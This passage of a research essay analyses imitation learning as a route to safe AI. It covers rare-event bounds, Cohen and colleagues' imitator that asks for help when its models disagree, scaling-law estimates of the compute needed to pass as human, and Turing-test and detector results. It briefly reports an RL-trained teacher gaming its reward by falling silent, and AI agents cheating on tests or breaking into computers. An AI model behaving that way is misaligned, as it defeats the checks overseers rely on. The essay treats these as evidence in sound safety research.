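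Ordinary training controls only the human-first divergence, and lowering it takes both data and compute, in amounts that scaling laws describe. For an event B that the person never causes, Q(B) is at most h², so by the log-loss theorem, limiting Q(B) to one in a million per trajectory requires about 2 million × ln(|Π|/δ) recordings. With about a million candidates and 99% confidence, that is 37 million recordings, or 148,000 person-years if each recording is a working day. Yudkowsky used much the same arithmetic to estimate 14 million days for a million predictors, which is within a factor of three of this figure.

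The theorem covers even candidates that hide their errors, as long as the imitator's future days come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. It does not cover an imitator given a job its demonstrator never held.

Limiting the human-first divergence still lets an imitator give some probability to actions the person would never take. A careful predictor does this because it can't rule out all such actions, especially in new situations. Cohen and colleagues showed in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a system seeking reward while staying close to the predictor can concentrate on those actions. In their experiment, a language model played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. They limited the teacher's total divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, because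 an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward.

A budget of ten nats is enough to make a behavior certain even if the original model shows it in only one of 22,000 conversations. The teacher also became much quieter under this budget, and Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one in 22,000 recorded conversations contained a teacher who behaved this way. If they were right, the predictor gave silence too high a probability. An imitator that only samples from the predictions would still rarely fall silent, so this error is much more dangerous when an optimizer searches for it.

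### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Cohen and colleagues designed their 2021 imitator for environments that can't be restarted. One of their examples is a sales representative who emails potential clients. Nobody can reset the relationship after a bad email or simulate the clients well enough to practice first. The imitator achieves a version of the ratio guarantee by underestimating the probability of every action and asking the demonstrator whenever this leaves some probability unassigned.

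The imitator starts with a possibly infinite list of models of the demonstrator and gives each a prior weight. The weights add up to one, and w is the prior weight of the true model. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability it gave to that action, then rescales the weights so they add up to one again. The imitator's own actions don't count as evidence.

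Next, the imitator ranks the models by weight and selects a top set. A model is included if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. The operators choose α, and a smaller value includes more models. For each possible action, the imitator finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set assigns to that action, and takes the action with that probability. These minimums usually add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, θ, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

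Suppose one model in the top set gives action A a probability of 95% and action B 5%, while another gives them 90% and 10%. The imitator takes A 90% of the time, takes B 5% of the time, and asks the remaining 5% of the time. If the set also includes a third model that gives each action 50%, the imitator takes A only 50% of the time, still takes B 5% of the time, and asks 45% of the time.

As long as the true model is in the top set, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action by itself than the person would be. When it asks, the person chooses, which adds θ times the person's probability of choosing that action. The action's total probability is therefore at most 1 + θ times the person's. Multiplying the values of 1 + θ from all the steps so far gives M.

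Theorem 2 in the paper limits the chance that the imitator loses track of the truth:

Pr(the true model is always in the top set) ≥ 1 − α/w.

Theorem 1 limits the queries. With θₜ for the probability of asking at step t and |A| for the number of possible actions,

E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ S, where S = |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

If the probability of asking is cubed at each step and summed over all steps, the expected total is finite. The imitator might never stop asking altogether, but it must ask less and less often. The probability is cubed because standard results on Bayesian prediction limit the sum of squared errors on observed data, and this imitator observes the demonstrator only when it asks, which contributes another factor of θ.

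Theorem 5 combines these results into a rare-event bound. Let B be a bad event within the first t steps and let E mean that the true model always stays in the top set. Then

Q(B and E) ≤ t²S / (27 [ln Z − ln ln(1 + Z)]³), where Z = [t²S / (27 P(B))]^(1/3).

The limit on Q(B and E) goes to zero as P(B) does, but only as fast as the cube of a logarithm. The limit holds no matter how harmful the event is, whereas the earlier theorems assume that harm has a maximum.

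Cohen and colleagues tested the method on their invented travel agent. For each of her three clients, she says yes to each of the four restaurant features with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which makes 3¹² = 531,441 possible agents. A client quits once the recommendations favor some other pattern over the right one by more than 100 to 1. With α set to 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked an average of 487 times, give or take 53, in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of 20 runs.

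On most steps no client needs a restaurant, and every model predicts no action. The imitator asked for help with about 4% of the roughly 12,300 steps that call for a recommendation. It was cautious when it acted alone. In one run, after 1,000 steps, the models in the top set gave one recommendation probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, and the imitator used the lowest, 0.11.

### What the guarantee costs

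If every possible agent starts with equal weight, S for the toy example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. But θ can't exceed 1, so the cubes can't add up to more than 32,768 in a run of that length, whatever the imitator does. The theorem is correct, so the bound holds, but it is too loose to explain why the imitator asked so seldom.

The query bound is this loose because it in effect grows with the fourth power of 1/w. The operators have to set α well below w, since α/w is the chance of losing track of the true model. If they accept a 1% chance, α is w/100, and S is roughly 24 million × |A| / w⁴.

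A natural prior gives a weight of about 2^(−k) to a model that takes k bits to write down. The table shows what this means for a choice between two actions. For comparison, it shows how many recordings log-loss cloning needs to keep the probability of an event that the person never causes below one in a million per trajectory, with 99% confidence and 2^k candidates.

| Bits to describe the demonstrator | Weight w | Query bound S | Recordings for log-loss cloning |
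|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10⁻⁶ | 6 × 10³¹ | 37 million |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 10¹²⁸ | 150 million |
| 1,000,000 | 10^(−301,030) | 10^(1,204,128) | 1.4 trillion |

An imitator could ask at each of its first S steps without violating Theorem 1. An imitator that had taken one action a second since the Big Bang would have taken only about 4 × 10¹⁷ actions, so even at 20 bits the theorem guarantees nothing within any useful time. A million bits is 125 kilobytes, or about 20,000 words of plain text, which seems a modest amount for describing everything that distinguishes one person's conduct from another's.

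The amount of data that log-loss cloning needs grows only in proportion to the number of bits, but it requires independent, restartable trajectories. At a million bits and one working day per recording, collecting the data would still take 5.5 billion person-years.

Much of the gap may come from the proof. A predictor's total error typically grows with ln(1/w) when it averages over all its models, but can grow with 1/w when it relies on the single best one. Cohen and colleagues note that their bound resembles the second case. They call their proof circuitous and don't know whether a better rate is possible.

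The toy results suggest that the number of queries actually needed can be far lower. Picking out one agent among 531,441 takes 19 bits, so the imitator needed about 26 queries per bit. At that ratio, a demonstrator that takes a million bits to pick out would have to answer about 26 million queries. At ten seconds each, that is 36 working years, which a small team could record if its members could stand in for one another. This extrapolation is optimistic, because the imitator could learn the toy agent's twelve probabilities separately, and no two possible agents differed only on rare occasions.

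Cohen and colleagues suggest lowering the bound by having the imitator watch the demonstrator for a while before it acts. The weights at the end of this pre-training become the new prior. If half the models confidently predict the wrong action, a single observation nearly doubles w, so a million such observations would make up for a million bits. At ten seconds per action, that would take less than a year and a half of work. In the worst case, one model disagrees with the truth only at the first step, another only at the second, and so on, so each observation eliminates one model and w hardly rises.

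Real recordings probably contain both cases. Models that mispredict everyday behavior should lose their weight quickly, and general data about people may eliminate many of them before anyone records the demonstrator. Models that are wrong only in rare situations remain. These matter most for safety, but they may not cause many queries, since they predict almost every action correctly.

Even very successful pre-training leaves the formal bound weak. Suppose that it raises w to one half. With two possible actions and a 1% chance of losing track, S is still about a billion. Rearranged, Theorem 5 keeps the probability of a bad event below q if

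P(B) ≤ q · exp(−(t²S/q)^(1/3)).

For a q of 1% and only a thousand actions, Theorem 5 requires the person's own probability of causing the event to be below 10^(−199,000). A cruder argument shows that a probability below 10^(−303) is enough, because θ is at most 1 and so M is at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Theorem 5 gives a better bound than this only after about 300 billion actions. Operators who wanted a one in a million chance of losing track, instead of 1%, would also have to multiply S by a trillion.

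In practice, the proof protects against events that the demonstrator would never cause. While the true model is in the top set, the imitator gives such an event a probability of exactly zero, however large M is. This is valuable if some actions are impossible for the demonstrator. But if the true model gives every keystroke at least a tiny probability, no sequence of keystrokes is impossible, and the guarantee offers almost no protection.

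The bound is weak partly because of the factor 1 + θ. When the imitator is certain to ask, the person makes the choice and the risk doesn't increase, but the formula still doubles the allowance. With the toy example's 487 queries, M is more than 10¹⁴⁶, although no client ever quit. A proof that counted only the steps on which the imitator could act alone might give a much smaller number.

Computation is a further obstacle, because nobody can track every program that might describe a person. In their later paper on reinforcement learning, Cohen and colleagues proved that a system that stays close to this cautious imitator stays at least as close to the demonstrator, which closes the loophole that their silent teacher exploited. They could not test the method, because they knew of no practical way to approximate the imitator. Training several networks and taking the lowest probability among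 them might be a start, but they were reluctant to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the networks cover every model that matters.

### When no model matches the person

All of these guarantees assume that one of the models is exactly right about the demonstrator, which is doubtful for a real person. What someone types depends on how they slept and what a colleague told them at lunch, and the record contains neither. Each keystroke still has a correct probability given only the record, but that probability averages over everything the record omits, and perhaps no network can compute it. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda called the assumption infeasible in many contexts. They thought it plausible that if the best available model rarely produces a bad event, the imitator rarely will either, but they did not prove it.

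Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied what happens to ordinary cloning when the assumption fails. Suppose the best available model has a squared Hellinger distance of ε² from the demonstrator over a whole trajectory of H actions. Log-loss training may then select a model whose squared distance is about Hε², so the error again depends on the length of the task, even with unlimited data. If ε² is one in a million and a day's work takes 10,000 actions, the squared distance can grow to about one in a hundred. Over a million actions, it can become too large to guarantee anything.

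A technique from statistics called the ρ-estimator does better in principle. It compares each candidate with every other on whole trajectories and selects the one that does best in its least favorable comparison. Its error stays within a constant factor of the best model's, whatever the length of the task. Making all these comparisons is practical for a handful of candidates but not for all the settings of a large network. Rohatgi and colleagues also proved that no method that adds up a separate loss for each action can avoid a factor of order H in the worst case, although their example involves an extremely small mismatch. For a simple class of models, they showed under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can do much better. Developers with an imperfect model class must therefore choose between more computation and less fidelity.

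Their trajectories start afresh each time, so the results don't extend Cohen's guarantee to a world without restarts. Work on asking for help comes closer to that setting. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) consider an agent that can query a mentor and tries to get through every round without a catastrophe. They prove that without further assumptions, any algorithm must either keep querying or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, because what it learns in one situation may not apply to the next.

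But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that an algorithm could learn if no mistake were fatal, both the query rate and the shortfall relative to the mentor approach zero over time. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this result to agents that must also earn reward where some mistakes are permanent. Its algorithm follows an ordinary learning method in familiar situations and asks the mentor for help in unfamiliar ones. It assumes that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. Both results require the mentor's policy to be learnable instead of requiring an exact prior, but neither shows that a real person's policy is learnable.

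Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's rare-event theorem also assumes that the demonstrator and the environment behave the same whether the demonstrator or the imitator chose the earlier actions. But a demonstrator who answers queries all day may become bored and careless, and one called into the middle of a negotiation may not read all the previous emails. Clients may also treat a company differently once they know that a machine writes most of its messages. The demonstrator's answers would then no longer show what they would have done if they had chosen all the earlier actions themselves.

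Engineers can avoid many of these difficulties if they can define the forbidden event in advance. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) adds a safety layer to a model that imitates human drivers. Before the car acts, the layer checks a sample of possible actions to see whether each would leave a fallback maneuver, such as emergency braking, that avoids a collision whatever the other drivers do. It then replaces any unsafe choice with a safe one. The proof of safety uses a model of how the cars move and needs no human data. The imitation error grows in proportion to the length of the drive if developers include the layer during training, but can grow with the square of that length if they add it only afterwards.

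This works because a collision is easy to define and a car's motion is fairly easy to predict. An office assistant would need an equally exact definition of harm. It would also need a fallback that is safe however other people respond, and doing nothing isn't always safe.

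## Language models and the compute needed to pass as human

The theorems on behavioral cloning cover how many recordings a network needs to imitate its demonstrator closely, but not how much compute. A language model begins as a behavioral clone, because in pretraining, its first phase of training, it learns to predict the next token of text that people wrote. Developers have measured the compute needed for text by training hundreds of these models at different sizes and recording how the loss falls as they add parameters, data and compute.

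In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) used these measurements to estimate how much compute it would take to train a model whose scientific writing an expert could not tell from a scientist's. They wanted to forecast when AI might transform the economy, and they reasoned that such a model must be about as competent as a scientist. Their method, known as the Direct Approach, also gives the most explicit estimate of the compute that faithful imitation requires.

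### From prediction error to a judge's verdict

A language model's loss per token is the entropy of human text plus the KL divergence between human text and the model. The Direct Approach uses that divergence to calculate how much text a judge must read to tell the model from a human. An ideal judge starts at even odds and knows both sets of probabilities. As in the first section's example, each token therefore moves the logarithm of the judge's odds toward the truth by the KL divergence per token, on average.

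Suppose the judge stops at 90% confidence, which means odds of nine to one in either direction, or ln 9 ≈ 2.2 nats from the start. Nine times out of ten the judge stops on the correct side and once on the wrong side, so the average net movement is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2 ≈ 1.76 nats. By a theorem of the statistician Abraham Wald, this equals the average number of tokens read times the average movement per token. The number of tokens is therefore

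k ≈ 1.76 / KL.

If the divergence halves, the judge has to read twice as much. Barnett and Besiroglu call the amount the judge has to read, k, the model's k-performance. In their example, if a chess grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a program from another grandmaster, the program will pass as a grandmaster in nearly any single game, because few games last that long.

Wald's theorem assumes independent samples, but each token depends on the text before it. Barnett and Besiroglu handle this by treating language as a stationary ergodic process, one whose statistics don't change over time and can be estimated from any long enough sample. They acknowledge that language doesn't really behave this way.

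Human judges also do worse than the ideal judge. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that an expert's log odds move in the right direction but more slowly, by a constant slowdown factor s. Equivalently on average, the expert notices only one part in s of the evidence. This gives

k ≈ 1.76 s / KL.

A judge who reads the model's own text gains evidence at the imitator-first rate, which training loss doesn't measure. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) derives the same formula but treats the two divergences as interchangeable because they nearly agree once the model is close to human. The travel agent's missing Michelin star shows how badly this approximation can fail. Training loss also doesn't capture distribution shift, because it is computed only on predictions that follow human-written text. A judge may therefore catch a model sooner than the formula predicts.

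### From a divergence to a training run

The link to compute comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), a DeepMind paper usually called the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced. Its scaling law is

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which the paper identifies with the entropy of natural text. The other two terms are the reducible loss, one part due to the model's limited size and the other to its limited data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training takes about 6ND FLOP.

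Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a reducible loss of 0.08 + 0.16, or about 0.25 nats per token. An ideal judge would need about 7 tokens to tell its writing from a human's. An expert with a slowdown of 53 would need about 380 tokens, which is less than a page.

If developers split each compute budget optimally between parameters and data, the reducible loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.154), where C is the compute. To pass as human for ten times as long, a model needs about 3 million (10^6.5) times as much compute. Liu's rule of thumb is that a hundredfold increase in compute doubles how long a model can pass.

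Barnett and Besiroglu based their two other inputs on guesses by colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI gives the median slowdown as 53.1. For the length over which a model should pass, the paper gives a 15th-to-85th percentile range of 3,129 to 141,714 tokens, which implies a median of about 21,000. That is several times the length of an average scientific paper, which Epoch AI puts at 5,600 tokens. The typist from the first section would need six or seven hours to type 21,000 tokens.

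With these medians, the divergence has to fall to 0.0044 nats per token. Under the Chinchilla formula, that requires about 10³⁵ FLOP, a model with 4 quadrillion parameters, and nearly 5 × 10¹⁸ tokens of text. Everyone alive would have to type full time for about 95 years to produce that much text.

Existing text falls far short of what the formula requires. DCLM-Pool, a raw crawl of the public web that researchers filter for training data, holds about 240 trillion tokens, or 1/20,000 of the required amount. If developers trained an arbitrarily large model on the whole crawl, with no limit on compute, the term for limited data alone would leave a divergence of 0.039 nats per token, and the expert would identify the model after about 2,400 tokens. Experiments suggest that a model can train on the same data about five times with little penalty. Even if each pass were as good as new text, the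 expert would need only about 3,800 tokens.

### How much depends on the constants

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) later showed in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the Chinchilla constants were wrong. They recovered 240 of the original data points by reading the colors of dots in one of the original paper's charts, then fitted the formula again. The original team's fitting program had stopped too early, and their paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which matters when D is huge. The new fit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

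With the new constants, Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.16 nats, and an ideal judge needs 11 tokens instead of 7. Making the text ten times longer multiplies the compute by about 400,000. The 21,000-token target now takes about 3 × 10³² FLOP, about 400 times less than before the refit. It also takes about 2 × 10¹⁶ tokens of data, which everyone alive could type in less than six months but which is still about 95 times the size of the web crawl.

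The table shows both sets of constants applied to this target and to three stricter ones. The ideal judge is arguably the better standard for safety, because a difference can cause harm even if an expert would not notice it. The third row still uses an expert judge but extends the text to about 6 million tokens, roughly what a typist would produce in a full working year.

| Target | KL per token | FLOP, original constants | Tokens | FLOP, 2024 refit | Tokens |
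|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert judge, 21,000 tokens | 4 × 10⁻³ | 10³⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 3 × 10³² | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Ideal judge, 21,000 tokens | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁴⁶ | 7 × 10²⁴ | 10⁴² | 10²¹ |
| Expert judge, one working year | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁵¹ | 3 × 10²⁷ | 10⁴⁶ | 10²³ |
| Worst-case limit of one disaster in a million, 100,000 tokens | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁹¹ | 4 × 10⁴⁹ | 10⁸¹ | 10⁴⁰ |

Every figure in the table is extrapolated far beyond the data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the Chinchilla advice on how to divide compute between parameters and data, but that advice is for models that people can train. The largest models used in the fit had about 16 billion parameters and were trained on at most 500 billion tokens. The model in the table's first row would need about 250,000 times as many parameters and 10 million times as many tokens.

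### The worst-case guarantee

The last row uses the human-first rare-event bound from the previous section, 1 − e^(−D). To keep this bound to one in a million over 100,000 tokens, the divergence must average no more than 10⁻¹¹ nats per token. The original constants then give about 10⁹¹ FLOP, or roughly 10¹¹ FLOP for each of the approximately 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

The log-loss theorem of Foster and colleagues set a similar limit with 37 million recordings, given about a million candidate policies. In their theorem, the squared distance from the demonstrator is inversely proportional to the amount of data, so halving it takes twice as much data. But by Chinchilla's measurements, halving the part of a language model's loss due to limited data takes 12 times as much data, or nearly 7 times with the refit. The theorem also assumes that one of the candidate policies matches the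 demonstrator exactly. No network of practical size matches everyone who writes on the web, and the web contains an enormous number of facts and habits that each appear only a few times.

A safe imitator of text may need less than 10⁹¹ FLOP, because the bound allows for the worst case, in which disasters account for all of the model's divergence. The 10³⁵ FLOP model in the first row has a total divergence of about 440 nats over 100,000 tokens, so the bound does not rule out a disaster every time. But a disaster with a probability of one in a million accounts for only a millionth of a nat. The model would therefore meet the safety target if less than one part in 440 million of its divergence came from disasters.

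Ordinary errors are mostly about vocabulary, rhythm and obscure facts, so a share that small isn't absurd. But nobody has measured it or found a scaling law for it, and an adversary of the kind Yudkowsky described could make it much larger without visibly changing the loss. The calculation does show that average loss can't be used to certify safety against rare events at any feasible scale.

Direct testing takes far less compute. About 3 million texts without a disaster would establish the one-in-a-million limit with 95 percent confidence. At 100,000 tokens each, that is 3 × 10¹¹ tokens. Generating a token takes about a third as much arithmetic as training on one, so a model with a trillion active parameters would need about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly what Chinchilla took to train. It is harder to recognize a disaster in 3 million long texts and to make sure that the test situations resemble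 those that arise in use.

### Objections to the estimate

E is a fitted constant, the loss that one family of networks, trained in one way on one collection of text, appears to approach. Critics have pointed out that it need not equal the entropy of human text. A rich enough family would approach the true entropy, but real models process only a limited stretch of text at a time, and a word may depend on something outside that stretch. If E were 0.01 nats above the true entropy, even an infinitely large model with unlimited data would still have a divergence of 0.01 nats. An expert with a slowdown of 53 would detect the model after about 9,300 tokens, so that family of networks could not reach the 21,000-token target.

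Other estimates of the entropy of English are too rough to settle this. Liu converts Chinchilla's E to 0.54 bits per character and compares it with older estimates. In 1951, Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text and estimated 0.6 to 1.3 bits. Contestants in a long-running competition to compress a sample of Wikipedia seem to be approaching 0.8. Most of these figures are upper limits, so they don't contradict Chinchilla's. But the 21,000-token target corresponds to a divergence of only 0.0014 bits per character. Besiroglu and colleagues give their value of E a standard error of 0.03 nats per token, which is about seven times the target divergence. Even if someone trained the 10³⁵ FLOP model, they couldn't confirm that it had reached the target by subtracting E from its loss.

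The slowdown factor is a guess. Epoch AI calls it perhaps the most subjective input, and the 15th and 85th percentiles of the colleagues' estimates were 9.84 and 290. With the original constants and all else equal, a slowdown of 9.84 puts the compute at 10⁴⁰ FLOP, and a slowdown of 290 puts it at 10³⁰ FLOP. A lower slowdown requires more compute because it means the judge is better at telling the model from a human.

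Liu made a rough estimate from *Human or Not?*, a 2023 online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was human. Players were right 60 to 70 percent of the time after about 30 to 50 tokens, which suggests that they gained 0.01 to 0.03 nats per token. If the partner was GPT-4, the slowdown is between 5 and 14, based on the divergence of 0.14 nats that Liu calculates from GPT-4's estimated training compute. That would raise the compute needed for the 21,000-token target to between 10³⁹ and 10⁴² FLOP. But the game used several models, which were playing characters in a conversation, while the 0.14 nats refers to predicting web text.

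Barnett and Besiroglu proposed a cleaner experiment in which volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop once they were 90 percent sure of its source. Volunteers would be rewarded for speed and for accurate confidence, and the experimenters would compare their speed with that of an ideal judge. Liu objects that nobody can compute the ideal judge's odds, because nobody knows the true probability that a human would write a phrase absent from the records. He suggests having volunteers tell two language models apart instead, because both models' probabilities are known.

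*Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) questions whether a constant slowdown in updating describes people. Judges who knew they were too cautious could update faster. The reviewer thinks people also misread evidence and move toward the wrong answer, which the formula doesn't allow.

The review also raises the possibility that a model is nearly perfect except for rare, obvious giveaways. Suppose a model matches human text exactly but makes an unmistakable slip once in 10,000 tokens. The human-first divergence is then a ten-thousandth of a nat, and the formula gives about 17,600 tokens for an ideal judge to detect the model. The true average when the judge is reading the model's text is about 8,900 tokens, so the formula is off by a factor of about two, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the slowdown.

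Barnett and Besiroglu call their estimate highly speculative and think the choice of text length may add even more uncertainty than the scaling law. If 5,600 tokens were enough, the original constants would give 2 × 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁵. They also warn that the law comes from internet text and may not hold for scientific writing. Another problem is that a scientist spends months in a laboratory before writing a paper, while a model could learn to write convincingly about experiments that nobody ran. A judge who only reads the paper might not notice.

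### Capability at a fraction of the price

Barnett and Besiroglu present their figure as an upper bound on the compute needed for human-level ability. If nobody can tell a model's work from an expert's, the work must be about as good, since a consistent flaw would let people identify the model. But a model can match an expert's ability and still be distinguishable, as Yudkowsky's Go example showed, and there may be ways to learn a skill that take less compute than imitating skilled people. For imitation itself, the figure is an estimate of the compute one method would need with 2022 algorithms, so better algorithms could lower it.

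Epoch AI described the bound as soft and thought it unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high, as long as language models like today's remained the main approach. Its forecasting model therefore lowered the compute requirement by reducing its distance from 10²⁵ FLOP by two sevenths on a logarithmic scale, which turns 10³⁵ into about 10³².

Frontier models are still trained with far less compute than either number. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and informal estimates put the biggest runs of 2026 at around 10²⁷. Under the original constants, an ideal judge would need 21 tokens to identify a purely predictive model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and an expert would need about 1,100. With the refit, the expert would need about 2,000. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.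 If that growth continued, training compute would reach 3 × 10³² FLOP in about eight years and 10³⁵ in twelve, but developers would run out of human text much sooner.

Yet models trained with around 10²⁷ FLOP already solve open problems in mathematics and finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. That much compute is about a hundred-millionth of what the original constants require for imitating a scientist, or 1/280,000 of what the refit requires. Better algorithms explain part of the gap. Epoch AI started by assuming that they cut the compute needed for a given result by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or about fortyfold over four years. After allowing for that, the remaining gap is a factor of between 7,000 and 3 million.

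Yudkowsky and Wei Dai expected this order of events, with human-level ability in demanding work arriving well before close imitation. It also fits Christiano's view, because these models got much of their ability from predicting human text. Rough imitation turned out to be an efficient way to gain skill. Removing the last small part of the divergence still takes a lot of compute, and developers have had little reason to do it.

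AI developers' use of compute also suggests that they put task performance ahead of matching human text. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, partly because post-training improved performance more than the same amount of additional pretraining would have. Post-training often uses reinforcement learning to improve a model's performance on tasks, rather than training it to match human text.

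### How well models pass in practice

In a Turing test, a judge talks to a hidden partner by text and decides whether the partner is human. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran a public version online. Judges took GPT-4 for a human in 49.7% of games with its best prompt, compared with 66% for real people and 22% for ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Judges who knew more about language models or had played more games were better at spotting the machine. The slowdown factor therefore depends on the judge's experience, and a model that passes now may fail against the same judge once that judge has more experience.

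Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used a harder version of the test, in which the judge talks to a human and a machine at the same time and decides which is the human. They ran 1,023 games with students and paid online participants, with conversations lasting about four minutes and eight messages. Some models received only a short instruction to pass as human, while others were also told to play a shy young person who uses slang and knows internet culture.

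| System | Judges who picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, but they would pick a perfect copy only half the time. The model therefore deceived judges without imitating people faithfully. It differed from the human participants in some way that judges found more human, and a judge who learned this could reverse every verdict and be right 73% of the time. A constant slowdown can't explain the result, because it assumes that judges move toward the truth, however slowly. The reviewer's suggestion that people misread evidence fits better.

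Most judges made small talk or asked about feelings and opinions. They were most accurate when they said something bizarre or tried to override the model's instructions, but few did. Missing knowledge was also a useful clue, because a convincing imitator has to be ignorant of most things. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that tests like these show only that a model can briefly seem like a generic person to strangers. GPT-4.5 wasn't imitating a specific person, so the judges had no one to compare it with.

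Software does much better than people at recognizing machine text. Epoch AI tested the versions of three commercial detectors available in June 2026 on passages of about 500 words. The human passages came from 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists who published before 2022. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one passage per author from a brief prompt and another after reading five samples of the author's work.

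With the brief prompt, no detector missed more than 2 of the 297 machine passages. Two of the three detectors never mistook a human passage for a machine's, and the third did so for 4% of them. When the models imitated an author, the detectors missed 10%, 11% and 18% of the passages. They missed scientific passages most often, at rates of 24 to 29%, and one detector missed nearly half of Gemini's.

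About 2,500 words by one person, a tiny amount of data, can thus make a model noticeably harder to detect. But the detectors only checked whether a machine had written the passage, not whether it sounded like that author, let alone whether the author would have said it.

A model's k-performance depends heavily on the detector. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) found that errors rise only slightly on short passages, but that one open-source detector flagged between 30% and 78% of human text as artificial, depending on the setting. A text of 500 words, or roughly 650 tokens, may fool most people and still give a good detector more than enough evidence.

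### What post-training changes

These tests don't check the Direct Approach's predictions, because the systems in them were mostly chat products and the scaling law describes models that only predict text. Developers use post-training to make a model patient, knowledgeable and tidy, and few people write like that. The differences between a chat model's writing and a person's therefore reflect both what the model failed to learn in pretraining and what post-training changed.

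The effect of prompts suggests that the second part is large and partly reversible. A persona description doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without further training. The style samples also helped models evade detectors that had caught almost all their ordinary prose. Comparing a purely predictive model with its post-trained version on texts of increasing length would show how much of the distance each phase contributes. It would also test the Direct Approach better than these experiments do.

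Liu mentions a 2022 experiment in which models such as GPT-3 appeared to predict the next token of a text better than people did, though this does not necessarily show that models have surpassed human fidelity. Older human data are consistent with this result. In 1978, Thomas Cover and Roger King had people bet on each successive letter of a text and estimated from the results that the entropy of English is at most 1.3 bits per character. Chinchilla's total loss is about 0.62 bits per character, although on different text.

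But human prediction scores are the wrong standard for an imitator, because predicting strangers' writing is a different skill from writing like a human. Writers don't need to guess what other writers would put next, and their divergence from their own behavior is zero by definition, however badly they would do in Cover and King's game. A model can beat every human at prediction and still have a divergence of 0.1 nats per token, enough for an ideal judge to identify it within about twenty tokens.

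Post-training also limits what we can learn about imitation from how deployed systems behave. When an AI agent cheats on a test or breaks into a computer to finish a task, reinforcement learning may have trained it to do so, and a faithful copy of a careful employee might never do it. Such incidents are therefore weak evidence against Cohen's proposal. Developers also train chat models to be polite, so their politeness is equally weak evidence for the proposal.

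A purely predictive model would have a different problem, because its demonstrators are all the people whose writing is in the training data, including swindlers, propagandists and novelists who write convincing murderers. If it imitated them perfectly, it would be about as safe as whichever author the preceding text suggested. Cohen wanted to choose his household for its character, but four people typing full time for a year would produce only about 25 million tokens, less than a fifty-thousandth of Chinchilla's training data.

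## Chess, where strength and human likeness are measured separately

Elo ratings measure the strength of chess players. A player's rating rises with each win and falls with each loss, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of the time. Researchers measure human likeness separately, by giving a program positions from games between people and checking how often its first choice is the move the person made. Measuring both for the same programs lets researchers test Yudkowsky's claim that copying a master such as Shusaku is harder than beating him.

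### Learning from people instead of from wins

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) took their data from Lichess, a free website where people had played more than a billion games. They divided players into nine rating bands, from 1100 to 1900, and trained a separate network on 12 million games from each band. They called these networks Maia.

Maia's design comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero. Leela plays against itself, and its network learns to prefer the moves that its search finds best. Maia's network learns by behavioral cloning to predict a person's next move. It takes the current board and each side's last six moves and assigns a probability to every legal move. Leela explores many possible continuations before it moves, but Maia plays the most probable move without searching.

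The tests used about 500,000 positions per rating band. They left out the first five moves by each side, which many players know by heart, and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, matched the human's move 33 to 41% of the time, and Leela up to 46%. Maia reached 52.9%, and each of its networks was most accurate for players in or near the band it was trained on.

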